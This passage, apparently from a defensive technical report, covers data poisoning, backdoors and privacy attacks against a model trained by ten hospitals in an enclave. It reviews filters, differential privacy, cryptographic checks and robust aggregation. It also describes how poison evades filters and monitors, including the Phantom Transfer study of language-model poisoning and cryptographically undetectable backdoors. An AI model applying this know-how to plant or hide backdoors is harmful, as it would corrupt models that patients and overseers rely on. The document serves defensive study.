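Measuring accuracy on a test set can miss this attack, because the attacker doesn't need the model to be wrong about new cases, only to react differently to certain training records. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once with up to 4,000 planted copies, and accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The effect of eight copies aimed at one image would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, the poisoned models performed their tasks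 about as well as clean ones.

Attacks on a whole class can be easier to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted mislabelled images in a set of tissue scans, one network's accuracy dropped from 89.1% to 82.0%. But they planted one image for every two honest ones, and they had a clean model to compare with. A consortium has no such model, so it sees only the 82.0% and may conclude that the task is difficult.

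### Hiding confidence scores and filtering records

The most obvious defence is to reveal less of the model's output. If the model returns only a label, the attacker cannot see small changes in confidence, and the *Truth Serum* method fails because the planted copies make the model wrong whether or not the genuine record is present. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) overcomes this by adjusting the number of copies for each target, so that the model is wrong only if the genuine record is missing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found up to 17.5 times as many training records as earlier label-only attacks. It needed 64 queries per target, so a limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop it.

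A query limit would be more effective against Furukawa and Oprea's attack, which took roughly 40,000 queries. But each of the ten hospitals expects its own copy of the model, and nobody can count the queries a hospital makes on its own computers. To enforce a limit, the consortium would have to keep the model in an enclave and answer queries there.

Filtering the data works against crude versions of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide their planted records, and a check for near-identical scans with conflicting labels would probably find them. The check would still need a way to tell which label is wrong, and it might discard the genuine scan because the copies outnumber it. Better-disguised records are much harder to catch. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried found 39% of the planted exchanges, and most of the exchanges it flagged were genuine. A language model used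 as a judge found 4%.

Since the attack works by turning the target into an influential outlier, Tramèr and colleagues also tried capping each record's influence on training. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of targeted poisoning, but it did not stop ordinary membership inference or the attack that uses half of the pool. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance. But poisoning could still triple the attacker's success rate, and the model's accuracy dropped from 91% to 87%.

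### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits each record's influence, but adds random noise and gives a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure $M$ has this property with parameter $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible models and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adds noise to the total. (Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability $\delta$, left out here.)

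The guarantee still holds under poisoning because it covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Let $H$ be the honest records, $P$ the planted ones and $z$ the target. The attacker wants to distinguish $H\cup P\cup\{z\}$ from $H\cup P$. These datasets differ only in $z$ whatever $P$ the attacker chooses, so the inequality applies to them.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, and the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient's scan is in the pool. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

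$$\frac{\Pr[z \text{ in pool}\mid \text{model}]}{\Pr[z \text{ not in pool}\mid \text{model}]}\;\le\; e^{1}\times\frac{0.5}{0.5}\approx 2.72 .$$

Odds of 2.72 to 1 are a probability of $2.72/3.72$, or about 73%. The attacker can't be more certain than that, even if it supplied all the other 99,999 scans. By the same inequality, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of the training records, compared with 59% in *Truth Serum*.

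The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. From the same starting point, the limit is 95% for $\varepsilon=3$ and above 99.99% for $\varepsilon=10$. Real attacks may fall well short of the limit. When Chen and colleagues trained with an $\varepsilon$ of about 3, their poisoning attack scored between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. But a cleverer attack might do better, since the guarantee only rules out exceeding the limit.

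Instead of prompting the model for the secret, Al Mamun and colleagues rank the possible numbers by how much better each one scores under the model than its neighbours. They say their attack bypasses differential privacy, but the secret ranked first only in runs with so little noise that their own results list $\varepsilon$ as infinite, which means no privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon=10$, the secret scored below the average of the wrong candidates. The experiment does show why people are tempted to cut the noise, since the model's validation loss (lower is better) was 4.81 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 0.71 with almost no noise.

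### The cost in accuracy, and what counts as one record

In Chen and colleagues' tests without poisoning, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the network. The tests used only 10,000 training images, and the loss is generally smaller with more data because the same noise is spread over more records. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large parameters, protected against their attack about as well and reduced accuracy less, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

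The guarantee above covers a single record. A patient with four scans in the pool is protected only at $4\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the 73% limit rises to 98%. For a hospital with 10,000 scans, the guarantee is meaningless. Protecting single records therefore doesn't hide how many of a hospital's patients have a disease, and Chase and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop their attack.

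The consortium could instead define $D$ and $D'$ as differing in one hospital's entire contribution. This would hide each hospital's statistics, but not those of the whole pool, and it would need far more noise. Suppose the enclave publishes only the share of scans labelled "tumour". Changing one scan moves that share by at most 0.00001, while changing all of one hospital's scans could move it by 0.1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has to be about as large as the change it hides. If the true share is 0.05, an error of 0.00001 is harmless, but an error of 0.1 makes the figure useless. Protecting whole contributors is therefore much more practical with thousands of contributors than with ten.

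Repeated use of the data also weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so a consortium that retrains every month with $\varepsilon=1$ reaches a total of 12 after a year. Anything else the enclave reveals about the scans needs its own $\varepsilon$, which adds to the total. This includes the results of data checks and the scores used to trace a fault to a contributor.

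## Checking data inside the enclave without looking at it

Nobody may open the pooled scans, but a program running in the enclave can read all of them. The ten hospitals can therefore agree on a program that tests each contribution and reveals only whether it passed. Such a program reliably finds broken files and often finds crude attacks. It is much less reliable against poison designed to look normal, and it will sometimes throw away the records of unusual patients.

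### How a blind check works

Medical researchers already analyse records that they cannot see. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, gives researchers random mock data for developing their code, runs the code on the real records and checks the output, as *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (2026) describes. A consortium could check its training data in a similar way:

1. The hospitals agree on the tests, the pass marks and what happens to data that fail. They write the code using mock scans or their own.
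2. Each hospital uploads its encrypted scans and cannot change them afterwards.
3. The enclave loads the checking code, and the hospitals release their decryption keys after the usual remote attestation.
4. The code decrypts the scans and tests each hospital's contribution separately, as well as the whole pool.
5. The enclave releases a limited verdict, such as "pass" or "fail" for each hospital, and deletes the intermediate results.
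6. The training code uses exactly the scans that passed. (Proving afterwards that the check took place requires signed processing records, which a later section covers.)

If the hospitals agree on the tests in advance, the tenth hospital can run them on its own machines and adjust its poisoned data until they pass. The consortium could keep the tests secret, but then the hospitals would have to trust whoever wrote them. They could instead agree on a long list of tests and have the enclave select some at random after every hospital has submitted its data, so an attacker would have to prepare for the whole list.

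### What the common checks can find

| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Unreadable files, impossible ages | Anything plausible | An agreed specification |
| Duplicates | An archive uploaded twice | Altered copies | None |
| Distribution tests | An unusual mix of labels or patients | Changes that leave the totals alone | Public statistics or the other hospitals |
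| Label-noise detection | Labels that differ from those of similar scans | Whole groups with the same wrong label | The labels in the pool |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | A distinct group of scans within one label | Poison that resembles the rest | None, but they need a trained model |
| Effect on a held-out set | Data that lower accuracy | Backdoors | A trusted test set |

A distribution test compares the make-up of a contribution with what the hospitals expect. Pearson's chi-squared test sorts $N$ records into categories and computes

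$$\chi^2=\sum_j \frac{(n_j-Np_j)^2}{Np_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of records in category $j$ and $p_j$ is the expected share. Suppose 5% of scans normally show a tumour, and the tenth hospital relabels 250 of its 500 tumour scans as healthy. Then $\chi^2 = 250^2/500 + 250^2/9{,}500 \approx 132$. Anything above 3.84 fails at the usual 5% significance level, so the test notices the change easily. But it would also fail an honest hospital whose patients are healthier and have tumours in only 2.5% of scans. Clean-label poison doesn't affect the result at all, because the labels stay the same.

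Label-noise detection checks individual records. One method, Deep k-NN, flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among the images most similar to it. *SAGE* tested this on 50,000 images, 500 of which carried clean-label poison meant to change the model's answer on one chosen image. Deep k-NN found only 19 to 219 of the 500, depending on the attack, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were harmless. Yet after this filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. The attacks seem to need a large part of their poison to survive, so a filter that misses most of it can still help.

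Activation clustering and spectral signatures use a trained network's internal activations, the list of numbers with which it represents each scan. The enclave therefore has to train once on the suspect data and again after removing the poison. Activation clustering divides the scans under each label into two groups and flags the smaller one. But it can divide any set of scans in two, and the smaller group may have come from a different scanner.

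Spectral signatures give each scan a score. If $h_i$ is the network's representation of scan $i$, $\mu$ is the average for its label and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most, the score is

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The program removes the scans with the highest scores. This works only if the poison changes the representations enough to determine $v$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the scans under one label lies a distance $d$ from the others in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. With 250 poisoned scans among the pool's 95,000 "healthy" ones, $d$ must be about $20\sigma$ to double the variance. Among the tenth hospital's own 9,500, about $6\sigma$ is enough, which is a good reason to test each contribution separately.

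*SAGE* reports uneven results. One backdoor, Narcissus, worked on 91% of triggered images when 1% of the training set was poisoned. Activation clustering cut this to 4%, and SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, cut it to 12%. With either method, the success rate of another backdoor, Wicked-BadNets, stayed near 90%. A third method reduced that to 7% but discarded so much good data that the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 95% to 55%.

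Poison can be just as difficult to detect in text. Furukawa and Oprea set their anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, but most of the filter configurations they tried found none of it.

The consortium can also measure how a contribution affects the model. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes an audit that leaves out one party's data at a time and retrains the whole model. For the ten hospitals, this would mean ten extra training runs. If accuracy on a held-out set rises without the tenth hospital's data, those data are probably bad. According to the survey, the audit cannot find backdoors.

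### Who supplies the reference data

Many defences compare suspect data with a reference set of examples that somebody has verified as clean. *SAGE* lists methods that need between 100 and 10,000 such images. It also cites a study in which five of these methods all broke down when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than random guessing. If the ten hospitals supplied equal shares of the reference set, one hostile hospital could poison 10% of it.

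An outside body could supply the reference scans instead, but its patients and scanners might not resemble the hospitals'. People also have trouble verifying that images are clean. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

*SAGE* proposes a method that needs only 22 verified images, but two of them must be confirmed poison. Against attacks on a single image, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding at most 2% of the training data. It was weaker against backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered images. A consortium rarely has confirmed poison before it discovers an attack, so this method is better suited to cleaning up afterwards.

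### Missed poison and discarded patients

Suppose a check finds 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If 250 of the pool's 100,000 records are poisoned, the result is:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 225 | 25 |
| Good records | 998 | 98,752 |

More than four fifths of the removed records are good, even though the check is quite accurate. The 25 poisoned records that remain are too few for most of the backdoors described earlier, but one fine-tuning backdoor needed only 15 to 23 examples. An attacker who expects this check could also plant 2,500 records so that 250 remain, though the planted records would then make up a quarter of the hospital's data.

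The same check is more useful for judging whole hospitals. An honest hospital with 10,000 scans would get about 100 flags, and rarely more than 130 if false alarms occur at random. The tenth hospital would get about 323. The enclave knows who sent each record, so it can report the excess without identifying any scan.

However, false alarms tend to fall on rare cases, such as scans of a rare tumour, because many checks flag whatever is unusual. If the pool contains 200 scans of such a tumour and the check removes half of them, the pool shrinks by only 0.1% and overall accuracy hardly changes, but the model has only half as many examples of that tumour to learn from. The specialist hospital that supplied the scans might also receive the most flags.

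The *SAGE* method discarded about 180 to 220 good images when its reference set contained verified clean images drawn evenly from every class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when the reference images were drawn at random. A reference set for the hospitals should therefore deliberately include rare diseases. *TraceGuard* treats poor data and poison as different targets, and searching for them separately helps because a scan's sharpness does not show whether it is poisoned.

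The enclave could also send each hospital a private list of its own flagged scans, since hospitals are allowed to view their own data. A careless hospital could then correct its labels, and a specialist hospital could confirm its rare diagnoses. But a hostile hospital would confirm every label and learn which of its poisoned scans the check had found.

### Checking on the contributor's own hardware

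The check can also run before the data leave the contributor. Lie and Maniatis (2017) proposed this in *Glimmers* for federated learning with secure aggregation. In their example, phones help train a predictive keyboard by sending numbers between 0 and 1. A malicious user sends 538, which badly skews the total, but the server sees only a masked number. The range check therefore has to happen before the masking, and the server can't trust the user to do it.

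A Glimmer is a small enclave on the user's device. It checks the contribution, adds the mask and signs the result. Only the approved Glimmer code can use the signing key, so the server can reject anything without a valid signature. Users can verify through attestation that the code is the version an independent reviewer approved.

This design would let a hospital's enclave use evidence that the hospital would never put into the pool, such as the pathology report behind each label. But the enclave has to get the reports from the hospital's own computer, and a hostile hospital could forge them. Lie and Maniatis also acknowledge that invented numbers between 0 and 1 would still pass a range check. A more demanding check makes cheating harder because the cheat has to fabricate matching evidence.

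The paper also suggests hiding the test from the user by having the server send it to the Glimmer in encrypted form. Because a secret test could leak the user's data, a separate program lets out only messages with a fixed format and a single bit of information. The test could still misuse that bit. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments.

### Testing distributions with cryptography

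Consortia that use MPC can run distribution tests without an enclave. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) combines MPC with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about them. Each organisation loads its data into both systems before the others reveal their tests, and a cryptographic check then confirms that the two copies match. The protocol holds each organisation to its original data, so one that dislikes the tests can't pretend that its network failed and come back with different data.

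Each organisation then proves to the others that it has correctly calculated statistics such as the range, mean or histogram of its data. When a test covers several organisations' data, MPC handles only the final comparison. This saves a lot of work because the parties don't have to compute each dataset's statistics jointly. Two banks with 41,188 records each could test 21 attributes in 29 seconds. The method was 77 to 264 times faster than doing everything in MPC.

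Most of the 29 seconds went on one test of whether the mix of ages, jobs, education levels and marital statuses was balanced. These attributes had 37,500 possible combinations, so *HOLMES* compresses the counts into 200 numbers instead of handling each count separately. If $c$ is the list of counts, $p$ the expected shares and $R$ a table of random plus and minus ones with 200 rows, the protocol compares $Rc$ with $N\,Rp$. This random projection roughly preserves distances, so a large difference between the actual and expected counts remains large.

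Chang and colleagues also measured how much corruption the tests could detect. They simulated 40,000 values, gave the attacker half of them and changed the attacker's values by one unit at a time. The chi-squared tests detected the corruption once about 5% of the attacker's values were wrong, the tests of the mean at about 10%, and the test of the variance at about 13%. Larger changes would be easier to detect. But the tenth hospital poisons only 2.5% of its scans, and tests on age or diagnosis don't examine the images.

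*HOLMES* leaves the organisations to decide which tests they need and what to compare the data with. *Proof-of-Data* (2025) has a similar protocol that checks a device's hidden data against the distribution the device reports. Data that passes is consistent with that distribution but could still be poor.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

Even a single "pass" or "fail" reveals something about the hidden data, and repeated tests can reveal a lot. Chang and colleagues give the example of an organisation that runs a medical study and wants to keep the drug's average efficacy secret. Another organisation asks whether the average is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until the test passes. If it could ask whether the average was above or below a number, it could identify one of 100 possible values in seven questions, since each answer halves the range.

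Duplicate checks are especially risky. The tenth hospital might have an old scan of the politician from the previous section. If it uploads the scan and the enclave reports a duplicate, the hospital learns that the politician's scan is already in the pool, without any poisoning or statistics. The enclave should therefore remove duplicates without reporting them.

Chang and colleagues suggest allowing only a fixed list of harmless tests or limiting how many can be run. Limiting each hospital to one upload per training session would also stop an attacker from using the verdicts to improve its poisoned data. Adding noise to the verdicts could provide differential privacy, but would make some of them wrong.

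### Checks in existing products

Companies already sell "data clean rooms", which let several parties analyse their combined data without handing it to one another. Some include parts of the blind check. Decentriq's *Python SDK* runs database queries in an enclave and includes a tool for verifying table structure. Decentriq's *Data lab* produces a validation report for uploaded data and can return whether the data passed.

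Databricks runs its clean rooms in an isolated part of its cloud, shows the parties only metadata and lets them review each other's code before approving it. According to Databricks Labs, any change to the code needs a new approval. A provider can also hide its code, in which case the other party approves it knowing only its inputs and outputs.

On the health platform BeeKeeperAI, as Microsoft describes it, the data owner selects records that match the algorithm developer's specification and then encrypts them, so the party supplying the data is also responsible for choosing it well. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) presents a research prototype that shows participants trust scores for one another's datasets without showing the records. The scores reflect factors such as missing documentation and monitoring. Such features can prevent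 many mistakes, but 250 well-documented scans in the right format could still be poisoned.

### Phantom Transfer: poison that survives filtering

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could stop an attack when the defender knew exactly how it worked. The attack makes a language model speak favorably of a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, by training it on text that doesn't mention the target.

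The researchers gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love the target and had it answer 52,000 ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 suspicious patterns or that another model rated as at all favourable to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The researchers trained other models on these answers and asked each model 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite...".

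The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each of the 11 defences. One of these, random removal, is a control, so only ten were meant to stop the attack. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

| Defence | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with clean answers to the same prompts | 84% | 57% | 34% |
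| Language model looking for suspicious themes | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language model with a full description of the attack | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on examples of this poison | 56% | 0% | 36% |

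Some defences helped, and the classifier stopped the attack when the target was Stalin, but none worked for every target. The word-frequency filters and language models flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about as often as they flagged clean ones. The same kinds of filter found all the poisoned data in a simpler attack that used an odd trigger word.

This is a problem for filtering, but the attack would be hard for one of ten hospitals to carry out. The main datasets were 100% poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), a post about the work, adds that mixing poisoned answers to open-ended prompts with an equal amount of clean data "doesn't do anything". A hospital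 with a tenth of the data could poison at most 10% of the total.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of backdoors depended instead on the number of poisoned documents. A commenter on the post plausibly suggests that this is because clean data never contain the trigger and so can't counteract it. Phantom Transfer also has a backdoor version, which made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This version might therefore work with a lower share of poisoned data, but the researchers built it with a dataset that was half poisoned. They didn't test medical images, or whether human readers could spot the poison.

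They also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Direct questions worked better on models with the ordinary attack, where a language model acting as judge found something odd in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for the clean model. Direct questions did much worse on the backdoored models. An audit is still worth running in the enclave before the hospitals receive the model, because it can find problems that every data filter missed.

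### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a model with certain kinds of backdoor from an honestly trained one. Anyone who has the backdoor's secret key can change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering that input.

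One of their constructions works with any classifier. It adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a digital signature and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so testing without it will not trigger the backdoor. But a person who examines the model's parameters might notice the circuit.

Another construction can't be found even by someone who has the parameters and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

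$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$, while the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are supposed to be random. The attacker instead generates them with a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to $x$ reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Spectral methods fail for the same reason.

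These theorems concern a dishonest trainer. In the second construction, the attacker leaves the data and the training procedure unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. The tenth hospital supplies data but has no control over those numbers, as long as the attested code generates them inside the enclave or the hospitals generate them jointly. The danger is greater if the consortium starts from someone else's pre-trained model, because whoever trained it could have planted a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive further training.

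They think data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can find one. The experiments above reduce confidence in those methods, but the failure of particular tests doesn't prove that every test would fail.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what a poisoner can hide. Let $V$ be the secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and suppose it affects training only through the labels of a poisoned sample $S$. Let $B$ indicate whether the backdoor fires. If training successfully plants the rule, then

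$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is a program that has learned $V$ from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples could run the same training and recover the rule too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this. When the rule was easy to learn, both the attacker and the defender succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance.

The defender needs labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and a consortium rarely has these before it discovers an attack. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule. The method could help the hospitals investigate a backdoor they have already observed, but they can't use it to determine whether the tenth hospital's scans are safe to train on.

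## Combining contributions so that no single one dominates

Some bad data will get past any check. Robust aggregation combines the hospitals' updates using a rule that limits how far a minority of them can move the result, so nobody has to work out which hospital is at fault. Researchers developed these rules for federated learning, but a central enclave could also use them if its code calculated a separate update from each hospital's scans.

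Take a single parameter of the model. Nine hospitals' updates would change it by 1.0, and the tenth hospital's would change it by 100. The mean of the ten is 10.9, but the median is 1.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no weighted average can withstand even one hostile participant. If the tenth hospital wants the plain average to equal some vector $U$, it sends

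$$\Delta_{10} = 10\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{9}\Delta_i .$$

To make the average −1 in this example, the attacker would send −19. It must know the other nine updates to use the formula, and proofs in this field usually assume that it does, as a precaution.

### The main rules

Norm clipping shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit $C$ and then averages as usual:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right).$$

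If each of ten hospitals' updates is clipped to a norm of at most $C$ before averaging, one hospital can shift the average by at most $2C/10$ by changing its update. Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the ten proposed changes to each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the ten changes, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest change to parameter $k$, the result is

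$$g_k=\frac{1}{10-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{10-b}\Delta_{(j),k}.$$

The number $b$ must be at least the number of hostile hospitals.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Suppose at most $f$ of $n$ updates are hostile, and let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. Krum gives each update the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

and adopts the single update with the lowest score. This wastes the work of nine hospitals in every round, so practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

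Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server calculate an update $\Delta_0$ of its own from a small dataset that it trusts. Each hospital's weight depends on how closely its update points in the same direction, and the server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$:

$$w_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right),\qquad g=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

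This rule doesn't need an honest majority, because the standard of comparison comes from outside the group. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of participants hostile, a model that recognizes handwritten digits had an error rate of 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack.

| Rule | Hostile share tolerated | Hospitals out of ten | What honest updates need to have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
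| Norm clipping | No fixed limit, but each one adds to the harm | – | Similar length |
| Median | Under half | 4 | Similar values for each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | The share trimmed at each end, under half | 4 | Similar values for each parameter |
| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 3 | Small differences relative to their length |
| FLTrust | 60% in tests | 6 | Roughly the direction of the trusted update |

Yin and colleagues make the strong assumption that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. Then honest updates get closer together as each hospital adds scans, and the error that a hostile share $\alpha$ can cause shrinks roughly as $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of scans per hospital. But real hospitals have different patients and scanners, so their updates still differ however many scans they have.

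Krum's proof also requires the true update to be much longer than the typical distance between it and an honest hospital's update. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, its length must be about 4.8 times that distance if one of ten hospitals is hostile, and 9.1 times if three are.

### Poison inside the honest spread

Suppose the nine honest changes to a parameter are 0.6, 0.7, and so on up to 1.4, with an average of 1.0. If the tenth hospital sends −100, the median and the trimmed mean with $b=1$ are both 0.95. If it sends 0.6 instead, both rules still give 0.95, and its update looks normal. A shift of 0.05 is small, but the hospital can repeat it in every round and coordinate such shifts across millions of parameters. If the hospital is trying to plant a backdoor, the honest updates do little to counteract it.

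The median can have the wrong sign when honest participants disagree. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two hostile participants send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though the median is one of the honest values.

The same paper proves that Krum can fail against hostile updates that are small, close to the honest ones and pointed the opposite way. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbors, so it can choose an attacker who imitates the group over an honest participant. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an experiment with ten participants in which Krum chose the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack succeeded, and the model still performed well on ordinary inputs. Cao and colleagues found that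 a different attack, designed to reduce accuracy under Krum, raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%.

### When the outlier is honest

Suppose nine hospitals propose no change to a parameter and one proposes a change of 1. The outlier may be hostile, or it may be a specialist hospital with the pool's only scans of a rare tumour, whose change may help the model recognise it. The median is 0 either way, so the model may never learn to recognise the tumour.

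No rule can fully avoid this problem. If nine hospitals submit 0, one submits 1, and the nine are all honest, a robust rule has to return 0. But if the hospital that submitted 1 is honest and one of the nine is hostile, the honest average is $1/9$ and the variance of the honest values is $8/81$. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of $1/81$, one eighth of the variance.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that the worst-case squared error of any robust rule is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates, where $f$ of the $n$ members are hostile. For ten hospitals, that is $1/8$ with one hostile member and $3/4$ with three. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. With one hostile hospital in ten, their results put the worst-case squared error between 0.5 and 2.6 times the variance for MultiKrum averaging nine updates,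 and between 0.8 and 6.6 times for Krum. These guarantees weaken as the honest hospitals' updates differ more.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) compared several rules for combining models from 20 participants, nine of them hostile, who held very different kinds of images. The median blocked the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 62% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Krum discarded all 11 honest models and chose a backdoored one.

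FLTrust has a similar weakness, since its results depend on a trusted dataset that resembles the pool. If the trusted scans don't include the rare tumour, the specialist hospital's update may point in a different direction from the update computed on those scans and receive little weight.

### Letting an enclave see the updates

Ordinary secure aggregation rules out most of these defences. In the opening example the server would learn only that the ten changes add up to 109, which could equally mean that every hospital sent 10.9. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) gets round this by comparing the updates cryptographically while they are still split into secret shares. (Clipping is an exception, because each hospital can clip its own update and prove that it did so, as the next section explains.)

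*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) suggests a compromise. The server divides the participants into groups, uses secure aggregation within each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. This works better with many participants than with ten. If the ten hospitals formed five pairs, three hostile hospitals in different pairs could corrupt three of the five averages, and the median would fail. A server that colluded with one member of a pair could also learn the other member's update by subtraction.

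An enclave avoids the conflict because its code can read every update without showing them to the operator. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built such an aggregator, *SEAR*, on Intel's SGX. The main obstacle was the enclave's limited memory. An average needs only a running total, but a median needs all ten values for each parameter, and a modern model has at least millions of parameters. SEAR therefore has two ways of storing the updates and uses sampling to look for hostile ones. It was four to six times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system that offered no protection against hostile updates. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* similarly runs Krum, the trimmed mean and the median inside enclaves connected to a blockchain.

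### CrowdGuard: hospitals test one another's models

An aggregating enclave has the updates but no medical data to test them on. The hospitals have the data, but they could misuse one another's models to infer details of the scans behind them. CrowdGuard gets round this by sending the models to enclaves at the participants. For the ten hospitals, a round would work like this:

1. Each hospital starts an enclave and gives it the hospital's scans. The hospitals and the server check one another's enclaves by remote attestation.
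2. Each hospital trains the current model on its own scans and sends the result, encrypted, to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave sends all ten models to the ten hospital enclaves.
4. Each hospital enclave runs every model on its own scans and records the output of every layer of the network. It then looks for models that behave unusually.
5. Each enclave votes on every model, marking it as harmless or suspicious.
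6. The server's enclave sorts the ten sets of votes into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Within the larger cluster, it adopts the most common set of votes.
7. The server's enclave removes the models that this set marks as suspicious, averages the others and starts the next round.

The hospitals can check for a backdoor without a scan that contains the trigger. Rieger and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor changes how some inner layers respond even to clean images, although the final answer for those images stays the same.

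In step 4, the enclave measures how far each model's layer outputs are from those of the shared model. If $d_m$ is this distance for model $m$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance for the hospital's own model, it calculates $r=d_m/d_{\text{own}}$ and then

$$\operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2,$$

which makes large deviations stand out. It averages these values for each label, condenses them into one number per model and tests whether the numbers above and below the median follow the same distribution. If they don't, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. The repetition helps when several attackers plant different backdoors.

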